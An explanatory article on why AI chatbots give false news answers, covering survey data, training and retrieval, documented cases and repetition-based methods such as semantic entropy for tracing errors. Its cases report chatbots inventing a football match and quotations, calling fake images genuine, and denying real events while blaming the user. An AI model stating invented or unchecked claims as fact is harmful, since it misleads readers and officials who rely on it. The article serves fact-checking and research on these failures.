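# False news from AI chatbots, and why models repeat misinformation from their training data

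## How a chatbot answers a question about the news

An AI chatbot is a program that answers questions in ordinary language. The best known is OpenAI's ChatGPT, and its rivals include Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Each runs on a large language model, a statistical model of text that its developer has trained on an enormous amount of writing, mostly from the web. People ask chatbots about the news, and some of the answers are false. Chatbots have described events that never happened, attributed false claims to real newspapers and repeated propaganda as fact. Such propaganda is a form of misinformation, which means false or misleading claims in circulation, whatever the intent of the people spreading them. When those people know the claims are false, it is usually called disinformation.

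A false sentence in a chatbot's answer can come from a web page the chatbot retrieved or from what the model learned in training, and fixing a problem with the web page won't correct what the model learned. To trace the error, an editor or fact-checker needs some understanding of how the chatbot puts an answer together.

### How many people get news this way

*Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter of the annual Digital News Report from the Reuters Institute at Oxford, found that 10% of respondents worldwide use chatbots for news weekly, up three percentage points from 2025. Only 1% call chatbots their main source of news. Use for news ranges from 17% in the youngest age group to 5% in the oldest. Most of the growth came from parts of Asia, Africa, Latin America, and Southern and Eastern Europe. Press Gazette, a British trade publication, noted that use was not rising in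 the UK and the US.

The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026*, published in October 2026, uses a separate survey in nine countries. In *AI is becoming an information gateway*, Simon (2026), a co-author of the report, gives a figure of 9% for the six countries with earlier data, up from 6% in 2025 and 3% in 2024. Many more people see AI answers without going to a chatbot: 57% had seen or used an AI-written answer in a search engine during the previous week. But that number covers all kinds of searches, and when the Reuters Institute looked, Google was keeping its AI summaries off some news searches, especially those about breaking stories.

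Ofcom, the British communications regulator, gives a much higher figure in its *News Report 2026* (2026), with 21% of UK adults reporting that they use AI tools for news. Ofcom asked about the past month, while the Reuters Institute asks about the past week, and it defined "news" broadly to include what people come across in passing. Both choices push the number up, so the 21% does not show that use has doubled from 10%. *One in five Britons now using AI to access news* (Ponsford, 2026) notes that Ofcom put the question to its 5,397 adults for the first time this year, so its data cannot show a trend yet.

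The Reuters Institute found that, among people who use chatbots for news, 35% use them to get the latest news, 42% to ask follow-up questions and 33% to judge whether a news source is reliable. About 44% of chatbot users trust news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users. Across 27 markets, 4% of all respondents said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original story, while 9% use chatbots for news. This suggests that fewer than half of those users regularly see anything beyond the answer itself. These figures are self-reported and may well make people's habits look better than they are.

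### What the model learns before anyone asks

One real example is the question of why Anthropic withdrew its Fable and Mythos models in the summer of 2026. Anthropic suspended access to both on June 12 to comply with export controls from the US Department of Commerce. The Department lifted the controls on June 30, and access returned on July 1.

Before a chatbot can answer a question about the news, its developer trains the model in two stages. The first and longest is pretraining. The developer assembles a training corpus, a body of text running to trillions of words, and splits it into tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. At each point in the corpus, the model predicts the next token, and the training software compares the prediction with the actual one. The software then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the actual token slightly more probable.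 Developers filter the corpus beforehand, but pretraining itself does not test whether a passage is true.

A trained model can reproduce some passages that occurred very often in its training data, but it mostly doesn't store articles that anyone could look up. It stores patterns in which words follow which, and these patterns carry facts because predicting text well requires a good deal of information about the world. A national election covered in thousands of articles leaves a strong trace in the model, while a council vote covered in one local report leaves hardly any.

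A model at this stage is a base model, which predicts text and may not answer a question. Given the question about Anthropic, it might continue with four more questions, as if completing a quiz, or write the opening of a newspaper article. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it further on example answers, and then on ratings of its own answers. This mostly changes how the model behaves. It now answers the question, declines certain requests, and calls a search tool when the question seems to need one. Most of its knowledge of the world still comes from pretraining.

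### The knowledge cutoff

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date on which its training corpus ends. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives January 2026 for Claude Fable 5 and August 2025 for the older Claude Opus 4.6. A later model, Claude Opus 5, has a cutoff of May 2026, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. All three cutoffs fall before the events of June 2026. Using only its weights, any of these models could at best respond that it has no information. It might also deny that the withdrawal took place, or give a plausible reason for it.

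Every model is out of date when it is released. Opus 4.6 came out on February 5, 2026, about half a year after its training text ended, and the gap grows for as long as people use it. If someone asks a chatbot without search who holds an office or whether a ceasefire is in force, it describes the situation in its training text as if it were current, often without warning that anything may have changed.

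The training cutoff is also less exact than it looks. *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (Willison, 2026) compares two versions of Claude's system prompt, the standing instructions that a company places before every conversation. The Opus 4.6 version stated that Donald Trump was the current president of the United States and had taken office on January 20, 2025. Willison explains that without this statement the model would deny that Trump was president, because of its cutoff and what it had learned about his false claim to have won the 2020 election. Anthropic dropped the statement for Opus 4.7, whose cutoff is January 2026. But Anthropic lists the training text for Opus 4.6 as running seven months past the inauguration. Perhaps the statement was left over from earlier models. More likely, a few months of new articles had little effect compared with years of older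 ones, since people keep writing about an event long after it happens and the last months before any cutoff are always thinly covered.

Anthropic treated the summer's export controls in the same way. Its published prompt recounts the suspension and adds that "Claude knows about them only from this notice". A company can do this for a few facts it cares about, but hardly for the news in general. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the company publishes one version of the prompt for each current model, used in some chats with web search turned off, but does not publish the versions it uses with search turned on. An outsider diagnosing an answer that drew on search therefore lacks one of the texts in the model's input.

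### When the product searches the web

For most news questions, the practical way to keep answers up to date is retrieval, in which the product fetches web pages or documents when the question is asked and gives them to the model to answer from. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may search on its own when a question would benefit from current information, and users can also turn search on themselves. The product then rewrites the question as one or more search queries, sends them to search providers, and may send narrower queries after checking the first results. In OpenAI's example, a researcher's question about new cancer drugs becomes "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025", and later a query about one compound at one conference.

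ChatGPT normally rewrites the user's question as a search query, and the wording of that query determines which pages come back. The user's rough location can shape the query, as can details ChatGPT has saved about the user if the memory feature is on. Two people who ask the same question on the same day may get answers from different pages, so a fact-checker who fails to reproduce a reader's false answer has not shown that the reader made it up.

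Searches also differ in depth. In the simplest kind, as OpenAI describes it for software developers, the model passes the question to the search tool and answers from the top results. In "agentic" search, a model that works through intermediate steps examines the results and may search again. Some organizations restrict ChatGPT to stored copies of web pages. OpenAI warns that the age of these copies varies by site, language and region, so an answer with a search label may not reflect today's news.

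The retrieved text is added to the model's input along with the question. Retrieval doesn't change the model's weights, and what the model learned in pretraining still influences what it writes, so an answer that cites five pages may contain a sentence that none of them supports. OpenAI advises users to open a cited source and check that it supports the answer.

### One token at a time

By now the input consists of the system prompt, the question and any pages the search returned. The model uses this input to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one partly at random, usually from among the most probable, and adds it to the text. The model then computes new probabilities for the next token, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. "Reasoning" models write pages of working the same way before the part the user sees.

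Suppose the chatbot has written "Anthropic restored access on July" so far. If the input includes an accurate report of the episode, nearly all the probability should fall on "1". If neither the input nor the training data covers it, the probability spreads over many possible dates, and the software still picks one. Either way, the reader sees a date stated in the same even tone. Because the choice is partly random, asking the same question again may produce a different date.

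### Four routes to a false sentence

Now suppose that the finished answer gives July 10 as the day access returned. It could have got there by any of four routes.

- **Training.** Somebody published the wrong date, the article went into the corpus of a model with a later cutoff, and the model learned it.
- **Retrieval.** The search fetched a page with the wrong date, and the model took it over.
- **The user's question.** The user asked why Anthropic had waited until July 10, and the answer went along with the premise.
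- **Invention.** No text that the model had ever processed gave July 10, and the date came out of the token-by-token process just described.

An invented falsehood is a false statement that appears neither in the model's training text nor in any source it was given. A repeated falsehood is one that people had already published and that the model passes on, either from its training or from a page it retrieved. Researchers call a repeated falsehood that the model learned in training an imitative falsehood.

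Some answers are hard to classify under these definitions. If the retrieved page has the right date and the answer has the wrong one, the model invented the falsehood, even if the answer links to a respectable newspaper. A false premise in the question may be a rumor the user read online, in which case the answer repeats a published falsehood. It may also be a typing error, which nobody published and the model did not invent, so it makes sense to record that the user supplied it. Outdated news comes from the training data, but it was true when it was written, so the model is not repeating misinformation.

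The routes can also combine, as when a model accepts a false premise and then invents a quotation to support it. The sentence about July 10 reads the same whichever route produced it, so identifying the route requires testing the model and searching for earlier copies of the claim.

### Two meanings of "hallucination"

Most people, and many researchers, call any false statement by a chatbot a hallucination. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, describes this broad sense as "plausible yet nonfactual content". It covers both a conspiracy theory that the model learned from many web pages and a court case that never existed. Other researchers use the word only for content with no basis in the training text or the supplied sources, which excludes errors the model repeats from its training text.

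Cossio distinguishes factuality, whether a statement is true, from faithfulness, whether it agrees with the material the model received. A chatbot that accurately summarizes a page of propaganda is faithful but not factual. Another category, "extrinsic" hallucination, covers output that is inconsistent with training data or with reality. A falsehood repeated from the training data matches that data but contradicts reality, so the two tests give opposite results. A published "hallucination rate" may therefore include or exclude repeated propaganda, and readers need to know which definition the researchers used before they can infer anything about the training text from it.

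## Documented cases and how to record one

People who notice a false answer from a chatbot usually take a screenshot. It preserves the words of the answer, but seldom the earlier messages in the chat, the search setting or the addresses behind the links. Without those, nobody can work out later which of the four routes the falsehood took. Along with the full answer, a usable record contains:

- the exact question, with any instructions before it and any image or post that went with it
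- the product, the version if the screen shows one, and whether the account was free or paid
- the date, and for a breaking story the time
- whether search was on, as far as the user can tell
- the links in the answer, with a saved copy of each page, because publishers edit and delete pages
- how often the error came back when someone asked the same question in a new chat
- the evidence for what is true

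When recording a chatbot's answer, it is easy to leave out instructions that came before the question. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) is a European Broadcasting Union study of four chatbots, carried out with the BBC. The broadcasters began each question with a request such as "Use BBC News sources where possible". Someone who types the question without that request may get an answer from other pages. The study prints the request beneath its illustrated examples, along with the date and the broadcaster that asked, so readers can take it into account.

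The model version is harder to record. The BBC could report that the ChatGPT answers it graded came from GPT-4o and the Gemini answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash. But the free versions of Microsoft's Copilot and of Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, offered no choice of model, so the BBC could enter only "default", and readers have to rely on the date to identify the version. The companies have since moved to newer models, so the 2025 cases below show what kinds of error occur, but not how often current products make them.

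A chatbot may also give a particular false answer only rarely. The Northern Times' *Fact check*, a roundup by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, describes AI summaries in Google Lens, an image search tool, that changed when the same search was repeated. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in autumn 2026, Full Fact asked chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and found that an answer could change from wrong to right overnight. "Wrong in three of ten new chats on June 4" is therefore a much better entry than "Gemini gets this wrong".

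Two more entries, the company's reply and the route by which the falsehood reached the chatbot's answer, usually come later. The route is known only if someone can point to the text the falsehood came from, such as a cited page that makes the same claim. Otherwise the route is an inference, and the record should give the reasons for it.

### A football match that never took place

On October 16, 2025, Birmingham City Council's safety advisory group recommended selling no tickets to Maccabi Tel Aviv fans for the Israeli club's match against Aston Villa in Birmingham. The recommendation drew heavy criticism, and West Midlands Police wrote a longer report for another meeting on October 24. According to that report, Maccabi's most recent match in the UK had been against West Ham United in the Europa Conference League on November 9, 2023.

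*Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026) confirmed that there was no such match. Cooke is the chief inspector of police forces in England and Wales. An interviewee told Cooke's inspectors that the sentence came from a Microsoft Copilot search, and called it "an AI hallucination".

The police took weeks to admit this. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by members of the British parliament, traces how the explanation changed. On December 1 the chief constable, Craig Guildford, blamed "social media scraping" and denied that the match came from an AI search. On January 6 he told the committee that the force did not use AI and that the match had come from a Google search. Six days later he wrote to correct this, saying that the source was Copilot. The committee concluded that Guildford had not known about Copilot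 when he gave evidence on January 6, although others in the force had. It also saw evidence that the officers' use of Copilot was unauthorized.

Microsoft could not reproduce the error, according to Gizmodo's *British police used Microsoft Copilot for faulty report that led to ban*. A spokesperson said that Copilot combines information from several web sources, links to them and encourages users to review them. This describes how Copilot normally works but doesn't explain what happened in this search, and the failure to reproduce the error doesn't prove much.

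We know the error came from Copilot, but not how Copilot produced it. Copilot most likely invented the match, because the match did not exist and nobody has produced an earlier page that mentions it. But neither Cooke nor the committee quotes the officer's query or lists the pages that Copilot linked. If one of those pages had a mistaken fixture list, Copilot repeated a published falsehood. The interviewee used the word "hallucination", which can mean either an invention or a repeated falsehood.

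Other errors in the same report show why the source of each one has to be traced separately. The police wrote that the Dutch authorities had deployed 5,000 officers when Maccabi played in Amsterdam in November 2024. Guildford later called this number a "professional assumption". Dutch commanders told Cooke's inspectors that they had deployed 1,200, and that they had mentioned 5,000 to the British police only in connection with a match in Paris. This looks like a human mix-up. The police also wrote that Maccabi fans had thrown members of the public into a river, but the Dutch police described one Maccabi supporter being thrown into a canal by people apparently from a pro-Palestinian group. The Home Affairs Committee established that some of the claims about Amsterdam came from Copilot but did not identify the source of each one, so an outsider can't tell whether the chatbot or an officer reversed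 the canal incident.

The title of the Gizmodo article is also misleading about the consequences. On October 16, the advisory group recommended excluding the fans. The invented match appeared a week later, in the report for the second meeting, so it cannot have caused the original decision, though it became part of the case for keeping that decision.

### Headlines and quotations that changed

In December 2024, days after Apple launched its AI features in the UK, some iPhone users received an alert under the BBC's name that began "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, who was accused of murdering the health insurance executive Brian Thompson, had not shot himself and was in custody in Pennsylvania, as Mediaite's *Apple Takes Heat Over False AI-Generated ‘News’ Alert* reported. Apple's software had produced the alert without anyone asking it a question, by condensing several BBC notifications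 into one line. The other two items in that line, about Syria and South Korea, were accurate, according to a report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems have caused harm.

The BBC complained to Apple. By mid-January 2025 Apple planned to disable the feature, according to a headline in another AI Incident Database entry. No other company response in this section involved withdrawing a product feature.

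It is easier to establish where the error arose here than in most cases. The model was summarizing notifications already on the phone, and the BBC had published no report that Mangione had shot himself, so the falsehood arose in the summary. The reason is still uncertain. In *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline*, Willison understood the summaries to come from a small model running on the phone itself. He mentions a similar error, in which a *New York Times* headline about an arrest warrant for the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, became "Netanyahu arrested". That summary differed from the headline by only a word or so, but the difference changed the meaning. A useful record of such a case would include the original notification in place of the user's question.

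Chatbots can alter quotations in the same way. On May 29, 2025, the BBC asked Perplexity why Birmingham's refuse collectors had gone on strike. Under the heading "Key Quotes", Perplexity quoted Sharon Graham, leader of the Unite union, as saying that its members could not withstand "drastic pay reductions". In the BBC article it cited, Graham spoke of "savage pay cuts". Perplexity also changed the end of the sentence from "no mitigation" to "without any compensation". The meaning is close, but almost every phrase is different, as if the model had paraphrased the sentence and put quotation marks around the result.

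The same answer contained two more quotations, one from the union and one from a council spokesperson, which the BBC could not find in the cited articles or anywhere else. Anyone can compare the answer with the article to see where Graham's words came from, but the conclusion that the other two quotations were invented is inferred from the BBC's failure to find them. That inference is fairly strong for a public statement about a widely reported strike. It would be weaker for a remark at a council meeting that no newspaper covered. The European Broadcasting Union prints these examples without replies from the companies concerned.

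Attributing a crime to the wrong person is a much more harmful alteration. The Decoder's *AI assistants fail basic fact checking in BBC news study* recalls that Microsoft's Bing chatbot once accused a journalist of crimes that the journalist had reported on. The journalist's name had probably appeared on many articles about those crimes, and the model mistook the author for the offender. But the article recounts the case in one sentence, without the question, the date or the links, so readers can't tell whether the model learned this association in training or made it while reading search results. Anyone documenting such a case should keep a full record but can leave the name out of a published version, since search engines can find each new page that links the name to the accusation.

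### Old facts and denied events

Pope Francis died on April 21, 2025, and Leo XIV succeeded him in May. At the end of May, the Finnish broadcaster Yle and the Dutch broadcaster NOS asked chatbots who the pope was. ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot all answered Francis.

The three answers agree, but the evidence about how each was produced differs. Gemini's answer cited nothing and sent the user to NOS's own website, which suggests that the answer came from training text in which Francis had been pope for twelve years. ChatGPT linked to a Yle page and to Wikipedia's article about Yle, which doesn't mention the pope. Someone would need a copy of the Yle page as it stood that day to tell whether ChatGPT's answer came from training or retrieval.

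Copilot cited the Dutch Wikipedia article on Francis and stated both that he was the current pope and that he had died on April 21. The date of death was too recent to have come from the older articles in its training data, so Copilot had very probably retrieved it, yet it still called him the current pope. Turning search on would not have helped, though an editor who saw only the first sentence of the answer would probably have recommended it.

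In another answer, the outdated fact certainly came from a retrieved page. When the BBC asked whether people should worry about bird flu, Copilot answered that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006. The article may have been accurate when it was published, so a fact-checker would need to check its date as well as its claims.

A chatbot can also deny that a real event happened. The broadcasters Yle in Finland and RTP in Portugal asked Gemini why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space. Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams had spent just over nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days because their spacecraft malfunctioned. On June 10, 2025, Gemini told RTP that the idea of astronauts being stuck in space was a misconception and suggested that the user had picked it up from science fiction films or false news. Its answer to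 Yle was very similar.

The same denial appeared in two languages, so a chance error is unlikely. RTP's answer contained no links, so we can only infer how the model reached it. Perhaps the model had learned little about the episode. Developers also train models to challenge false premises, and a model with little information about an event may treat a true premise as false. The denial is especially awkward for fact-checkers because it is structured like a fact check. It names a supposed myth, corrects it and explains how the user came to believe it.

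Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, made a similar error when it denied that Mark Carney was Canada's prime minister, the Canadian news site rdnewsnow reported. Carney had taken over in March 2025 and won an election on April 28. Grok gave the right answer after several more messages from users. Such a correction lasts only for that conversation, so the next user may well get the original error.

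### A comedy program as a source

On June 4, 2025, the French public broadcaster Radio France told Gemini to use the broadcaster's own material and asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute. The question concerned a gesture Musk made at a rally for Donald Trump's inauguration that January. Gemini relied on a satirical segment called "Charline Explodes the Facts" and repeated a lewd joke about Musk's right arm as though it were news, without mentioning that the segment was satire.

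People still dispute what Musk meant by the gesture, so the record should name errors that someone can check instead of marking the whole answer "false". Gemini treated a comedian's joke as evidence and also altered it. In Radio France's transcript, the comedian says ironically that it "was" not a Nazi hello, and Gemini changed the tense and added "no, no" at the end. The link beside the claim led to a video from *The Telegraph*, a British newspaper, that contained none of the information in the answer.

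The second half of the answer shows how a claim can lose its attribution. Citing a Wikipedia page, Gemini reported that the gesture was one of Musk's appeals to white supremacists, antisemites and conspiracy theorists. Wikipedia attributes this claim to "some media outlets" and cites a *Le Monde* article that requires a subscription. Gemini gave no link to the Wikipedia page and left out the media outlets, which made some journalists' interpretation read as an established fact.

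Gemini named the segment the joke came from, and the transcript nearly matches. It is less clear how the text reached the model, because the link goes somewhere else. Retrieval is more likely than training, since the segment was at most a few months old. By asking for Radio France material, the broadcaster narrowed the choice of sources, and a satirical segment with the right keywords may have looked like the best match. The case therefore can't show what Gemini would have told an ordinary user, though the instruction doesn't excuse the answer. Radio France's evaluator worried that the chatbot had spread false information under the broadcaster's name without mentioning that the source was humorous.

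### Real pictures called fake, and fake ones called real

In March 2026 a large fire destroyed a building near Glasgow Central Station. Someone posted video of it on X with a caption claiming it showed firefighters in Tel Aviv. When a user asked Grok, the chatbot built into X, about the video, the chatbot said it showed a major blaze in a Tel Aviv building. Another user asked whether a photograph of the Glasgow fire was real, and Grok repeatedly answered that it was AI-generated.

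Both answers were wrong, and Full Fact's *Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv* (2026) explains how the fact-checkers knew. They matched the video to footage from the media company Vyro Media that the BBC had also used. They traced the photograph to a street near the station and compared its details with other pictures from the scene. Evidence like this belongs in the last entry of the record because another person can repeat the comparison without using a chatbot.

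The two errors probably had different causes. The video in the question already had a caption falsely placing it in Tel Aviv, and Grok most likely repeated that location. No such caption is on record for the photograph, so Grok may have invented its verdict. Full Fact asked xAI for comment and had received none when it published. Grok later generated an apology for misidentifying the video. That apology is another chatbot answer, not a response from xAI, and any explanation it contains is not evidence of what went wrong.

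Grok had made the opposite mistake a few months earlier, after a stabbing on a train at Huntingdon in eastern England on November 1, 2025. According to Full Fact's *Grok and Google Lens AI overviews claim fake imagery shows Huntingdon train*, a user asked Grok whether a picture of the aftermath was AI-generated. Grok answered that it appeared to be "a genuine photo" and that the scene matched eyewitness accounts. The picture was fake. When the user pointed out that ChatGPT had called it AI-generated, Grok stood by its answer, though it later gave another user the correct one. The eyewitness accounts may have been real, but a fake made to illustrate a news event will naturally match reports of that event, so the match is not evidence that the picture is authentic.

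The same problem came up in 2026, after a passenger nearly went out through a broken window on a Ryanair plane. Full Fact's *Fake image of Ryanair plane after passenger was nearly sucked out* showed that a widely shared picture of the cabin was AI-generated and did not match real photographs of the damage. The picture was among the fakes that chatbots accepted as real when Full Fact (2026) tested them for an analysis published on August 28. Several models gave false answers about circulating claims both before and after the charity had published its fact checks, and some of the answers were right a few days later. The record for a claim like this should therefore also give the date of the first published correction, because a false answer from the day before the correction needs a different explanation from one given the week after.

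Chatbots sometimes also supply details that support a fake. Fact-checkers at the news agency AFP found two examples, which the Pakistani newspaper Dawn described in June 2025. When asked about an AI-generated picture of a woman, Gemini said it was authentic and made up details about her identity and where the picture was taken. Grok called an AI-generated video of a giant anaconda in the Amazon "genuine" and cited credible-sounding scientific expeditions as support. Many users then cited Grok's answer as proof that the snake was real. Both answers combine two sources of error, a fake supplied by the user and details the chatbot seems to have invented.

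### False claims that were already in circulation

A widely shared video that appears to show a crowd on a beach in Goa, India, was said to show asylum seekers arriving at Dover, England. In *Google Lens’s AI overviews shared misleading information about images*, Full Fact describes searching with a still from the video and no text. The AI overview described "a group of people gathered on Dover Beach". Another clip circulated with the claim that it showed the Air India plane that crashed at Ahmedabad on June 12, 2025, and the AI overview repeated that claim.

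Google said, according to The Independent's *Fact check*, that the AI overviews were not the source of the problem. This is reasonable as an account of where the falsehood began. The overview very probably took "Dover" from posts that image search had matched to the still, since a model given only the picture would have been unlikely to name Dover. But the overview presents the claim as Google's own statement about the picture, and leaves out any sign that it came from the caption of a viral post, which might have made a reader suspicious.

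In August 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news websites, tested chatbots with a claim that Igor Grosu, the speaker of Moldova's parliament, had compared Moldovans to a "flock of sheep". The claim came from a fabricated news report that imitated the Romanian outlet Digi24 and included AI-generated audio of Grosu's voice. The Decoder identifies it as a Russian fabrication. Six chatbots repeated the claim as fact, according to TechBriefly (2025): Mistral, Claude, Inflection's Pi, Copilot, Meta's chatbot and Perplexity. Several of them cited sites from the Pravda network, a group of websites that spread pro-Russian claims.

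The fake imitated a real news organization, so an answer that credits Digi24 could arise in two ways. The chatbot may have found the imitation and mistaken it for the original, or it may have found the claim on another site and invented the attribution. Checking Digi24's own archive shows that the report is false, but the cited pages are needed to tell which explanation is right. Full Fact found a related problem in 2026, when Gemini cited fake news articles in an answer about King Charles. The linked pages existed and supported the answer, so a user who followed the usual advice to check the source would have found what looked like confirmation.

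If a chatbot cited a Pravda site, the Grosu claim can be traced to the cited page, provided that someone saved the page and it contains the claim. Chatbots that repeated the claim without such a link probably still found it through search, because the story was recent. A tester could check by asking the same question again with search off. If the claim disappears, that suggests it came from the search results. If it remains, the model may have learned it in training or may be repeating what the question assumed.

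## How to tell an invented falsehood from a repeated one

When a chatbot makes a false claim with search turned off, the claim came from its training data or the user's question, or the model invented it. Comparing ten answers and searching older text for the claim often shows which, while a single answer rarely does.

An invented detail tends to change from one chat to the next, because no particular text makes one date or name much more probable than the others. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), the researchers asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of one of them, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave July 3, June 15 and January 1, all of them wrong.

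A falsehood that many web pages repeat behaves more like a well-known fact. Training has made its wording probable, so the model can favor the false answer every time it is asked directly, as *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) points out. An earlier copy should also exist somewhere, since people wrote the pages. Both patterns have exceptions, so a diagnosis needs several checks, which are listed below roughly from least to most laborious.

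### Ask again in new chats

Each repeat needs a new chat, because earlier messages become part of the model's input and can make it repeat its first answer. The tester keeps the wording, model version and search setting the same, and turns off any memory feature. Three repeats are too few. If a model gives a certain false date in 30% of its answers, that date won't appear in any of three new chats about a third of the time, or in any of ten about 3% of the time.

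The next step is to group the answers by meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this into a number. Semantic entropy measures how widely a model's answers to one question differ in meaning when someone asks it repeatedly. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question, so "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" count as one. If p is a group's share of all the answers, then

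H = −Σ p ln p

where the sum runs over the groups and ln is the natural logarithm. The unit is the nat. H is zero when all the answers mean the same thing, and about 2.30 when ten answers all differ. This version needs only a count of the answers, so anyone can use it on any chatbot. The standard version also uses the probabilities that the model gave to its words, which a chatbot's users normally can't see.

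Suppose a tester asks two chatbots, ten times each, when Anthropic restored access to its models, and every answer is wrong.

| | Answers in each group | Calculation | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 | 0.361 + (2 × 0.322) + (3 × 0.230) | about 1.70 nats |
| Chatbot B | 9, 1 | 0.095 + 0.230 | about 0.33 nats |

Chatbot A gives six different dates across its answers, so it seems to be inventing them. Chatbot B gives the same wrong date nine times out of ten, which suggests that it learned the date somewhere.

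Semantic entropy doesn't measure whether an answer is true, and a chatbot that gave the correct date nine times would also score 0.33. Researchers mostly use it to guess which answers are wrong, so they find a low score reassuring. A fact-checker who already knows that the answer is wrong uses it to find out where the error came from, so a low score is a reason to look for a published source.

### What repetition catches and misses

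Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on older models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families. They sampled ten answers to each question from five collections, which covered trivia, general knowledge, biology, real Google searches and arithmetic. Another language model judged which answers meant the same thing. The researchers scored the method by AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen correct answer as more reliable than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1.

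Semantic entropy scored an average of 0.790 across 30 combinations of model and task. Ordinary entropy, which counts every new wording as a new answer, scored 0.691, and asking the model whether its own answer is true scored 0.698. Farquhar and colleagues regard 0.790 as a lower bound on how well semantic entropy detects inventions, because their tests counted every kind of wrong answer. These included "consistent errors learned from the training data", which they say the method is not suited to detect.

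The software's grouping could also go wrong. When a model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, it sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The software put these in separate groups and treated the model as uncertain, although the answers don't conflict. Anyone grouping answers by hand should first decide how precise an answer the question needs.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, tested how well semantic entropy detects errors that a model repeats. They called an error self-consistent if 15 further answers all had the same meaning as the original wrong one. On errors that varied, semantic entropy scored between 0.82 and 0.92 across models and question sets, where 0.5 is chance. On self-consistent errors it scored between 0.36 and 0.54, and in most of the tests it rated the wrong answers as more reliable than the right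 ones. In the Qwen and Llama families, larger models made far fewer varying errors but about as many self-consistent ones. If newer models follow this trend, a growing share of their errors will be undetectable by repeated questioning alone.

A model can give the same wrong answer repeatedly without having learned it from a false claim in its training data. Tan and colleagues mention misconceptions in the training data as a possible cause of stable errors, but they did not test this. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analyzed work by 53 computer science students who had sampled 50 answers to each question from models in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family. On graduate-level science questions, when at least 80% of the full GPT-4.1 model's answers agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. These questions were multiple-choice with four options, and shuffling the options showed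 that some of the agreement came from a preference for certain positions on the list.

Common misconceptions are the closest laboratory equivalent of learned misinformation. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite such misconceptions. They trained probes, which are small classifiers that use a model's internal numbers instead of its text, to separate true answers from false ones. The probes did far better than semantic entropy on the misconceptions but only matched it on ordinary questions. This fits the idea that a model asserts a learned falsehood consistently while its internal state still shows some sign of the error. But a probe trained on one set of questions worked little better than chance on another, and outsiders cannot run one on a chatbot whose weights are secret.

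### Reword the question

A question can supply the falsehood. *Importing Phantoms* (2025), a study of models that write computer code, distinguishes "induced" errors, where the user asks for a software package that doesn't exist and the model uses it anyway, from "natural" ones, where the model invents the package unprompted. The same distinction applies to news. The question "Why did Anthropic wait until July 10 to restore access?" supplies the date being checked, which "When did Anthropic restore access?" leaves out. If July 10 appears only in answers to the first question, it came from the user.

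Yes-or-no questions cause a related problem, because some models tend to answer yes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give models a claim and its opposite separately, such as "sixty-one is smaller than seventty-two" and "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two". A model that accepts both has contradicted itself, which anyone can see without knowing the right answer. A fact-checker can do the same by asking in one new chat whether access returned before July 5, and in another whether it returned on July 5 or later. If the model says yes to both, neither answer is good evidence of what it learned. But a model that has thoroughly learned a false claim will say yes to one question and no to the other, just as it would for a true claim.

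Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, found that their results settled after about ten rewordings of each question. They tested two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, on trivia and factual questions without search. Of the questions that the models first got wrong, 62% got a correct answer under some other wording or setting. Another 36% never did, and in the remaining 2% the model expressed uncertainty at some point. When the researchers added an instruction inviting the model to answer "I don't know", the 36% group shrank to 4% and the uncertain group grew to 32%.

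That instruction is worth adding to some of the rewordings. A model that drops a claim when given an easy way to do so probably had little basis for it. A model should more often stick to a falsehood it learned from many pages, though Kim and colleagues did not trace any of the errors to training text. They count a question as persistently wrong if every answer is wrong, even when the wrong answers differ. To diagnose the error, the tester should therefore record what each answer said as well as whether it was right.

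Researchers use the word "confabulation" in nearly opposite ways. Kim and colleagues use it for the persistent errors, while Farquhar and colleagues use it for arbitrary errors that change from one attempt to the next, even though Yarin Gal is an author of both papers. An editor who reads that a chatbot "confabulated" needs to find out which definition the writer is using.

### Ask about the surrounding facts

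A published story usually has details around it, and a model that learned the story may have learned some of them too. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a similar idea to build a score called neighbor-consistency belief. They wrote roughly eight related questions for each fact and asked each question ten times. The score is the share of correct answers to the main question, multiplied by the geometric mean of the shares for the related ones. A low share on one related question lowers a geometric mean more than it would an ordinary average. If the model always gets the main question right and gets three related ones right 90%, 90% and 10% of the time, the score is about 0.43.

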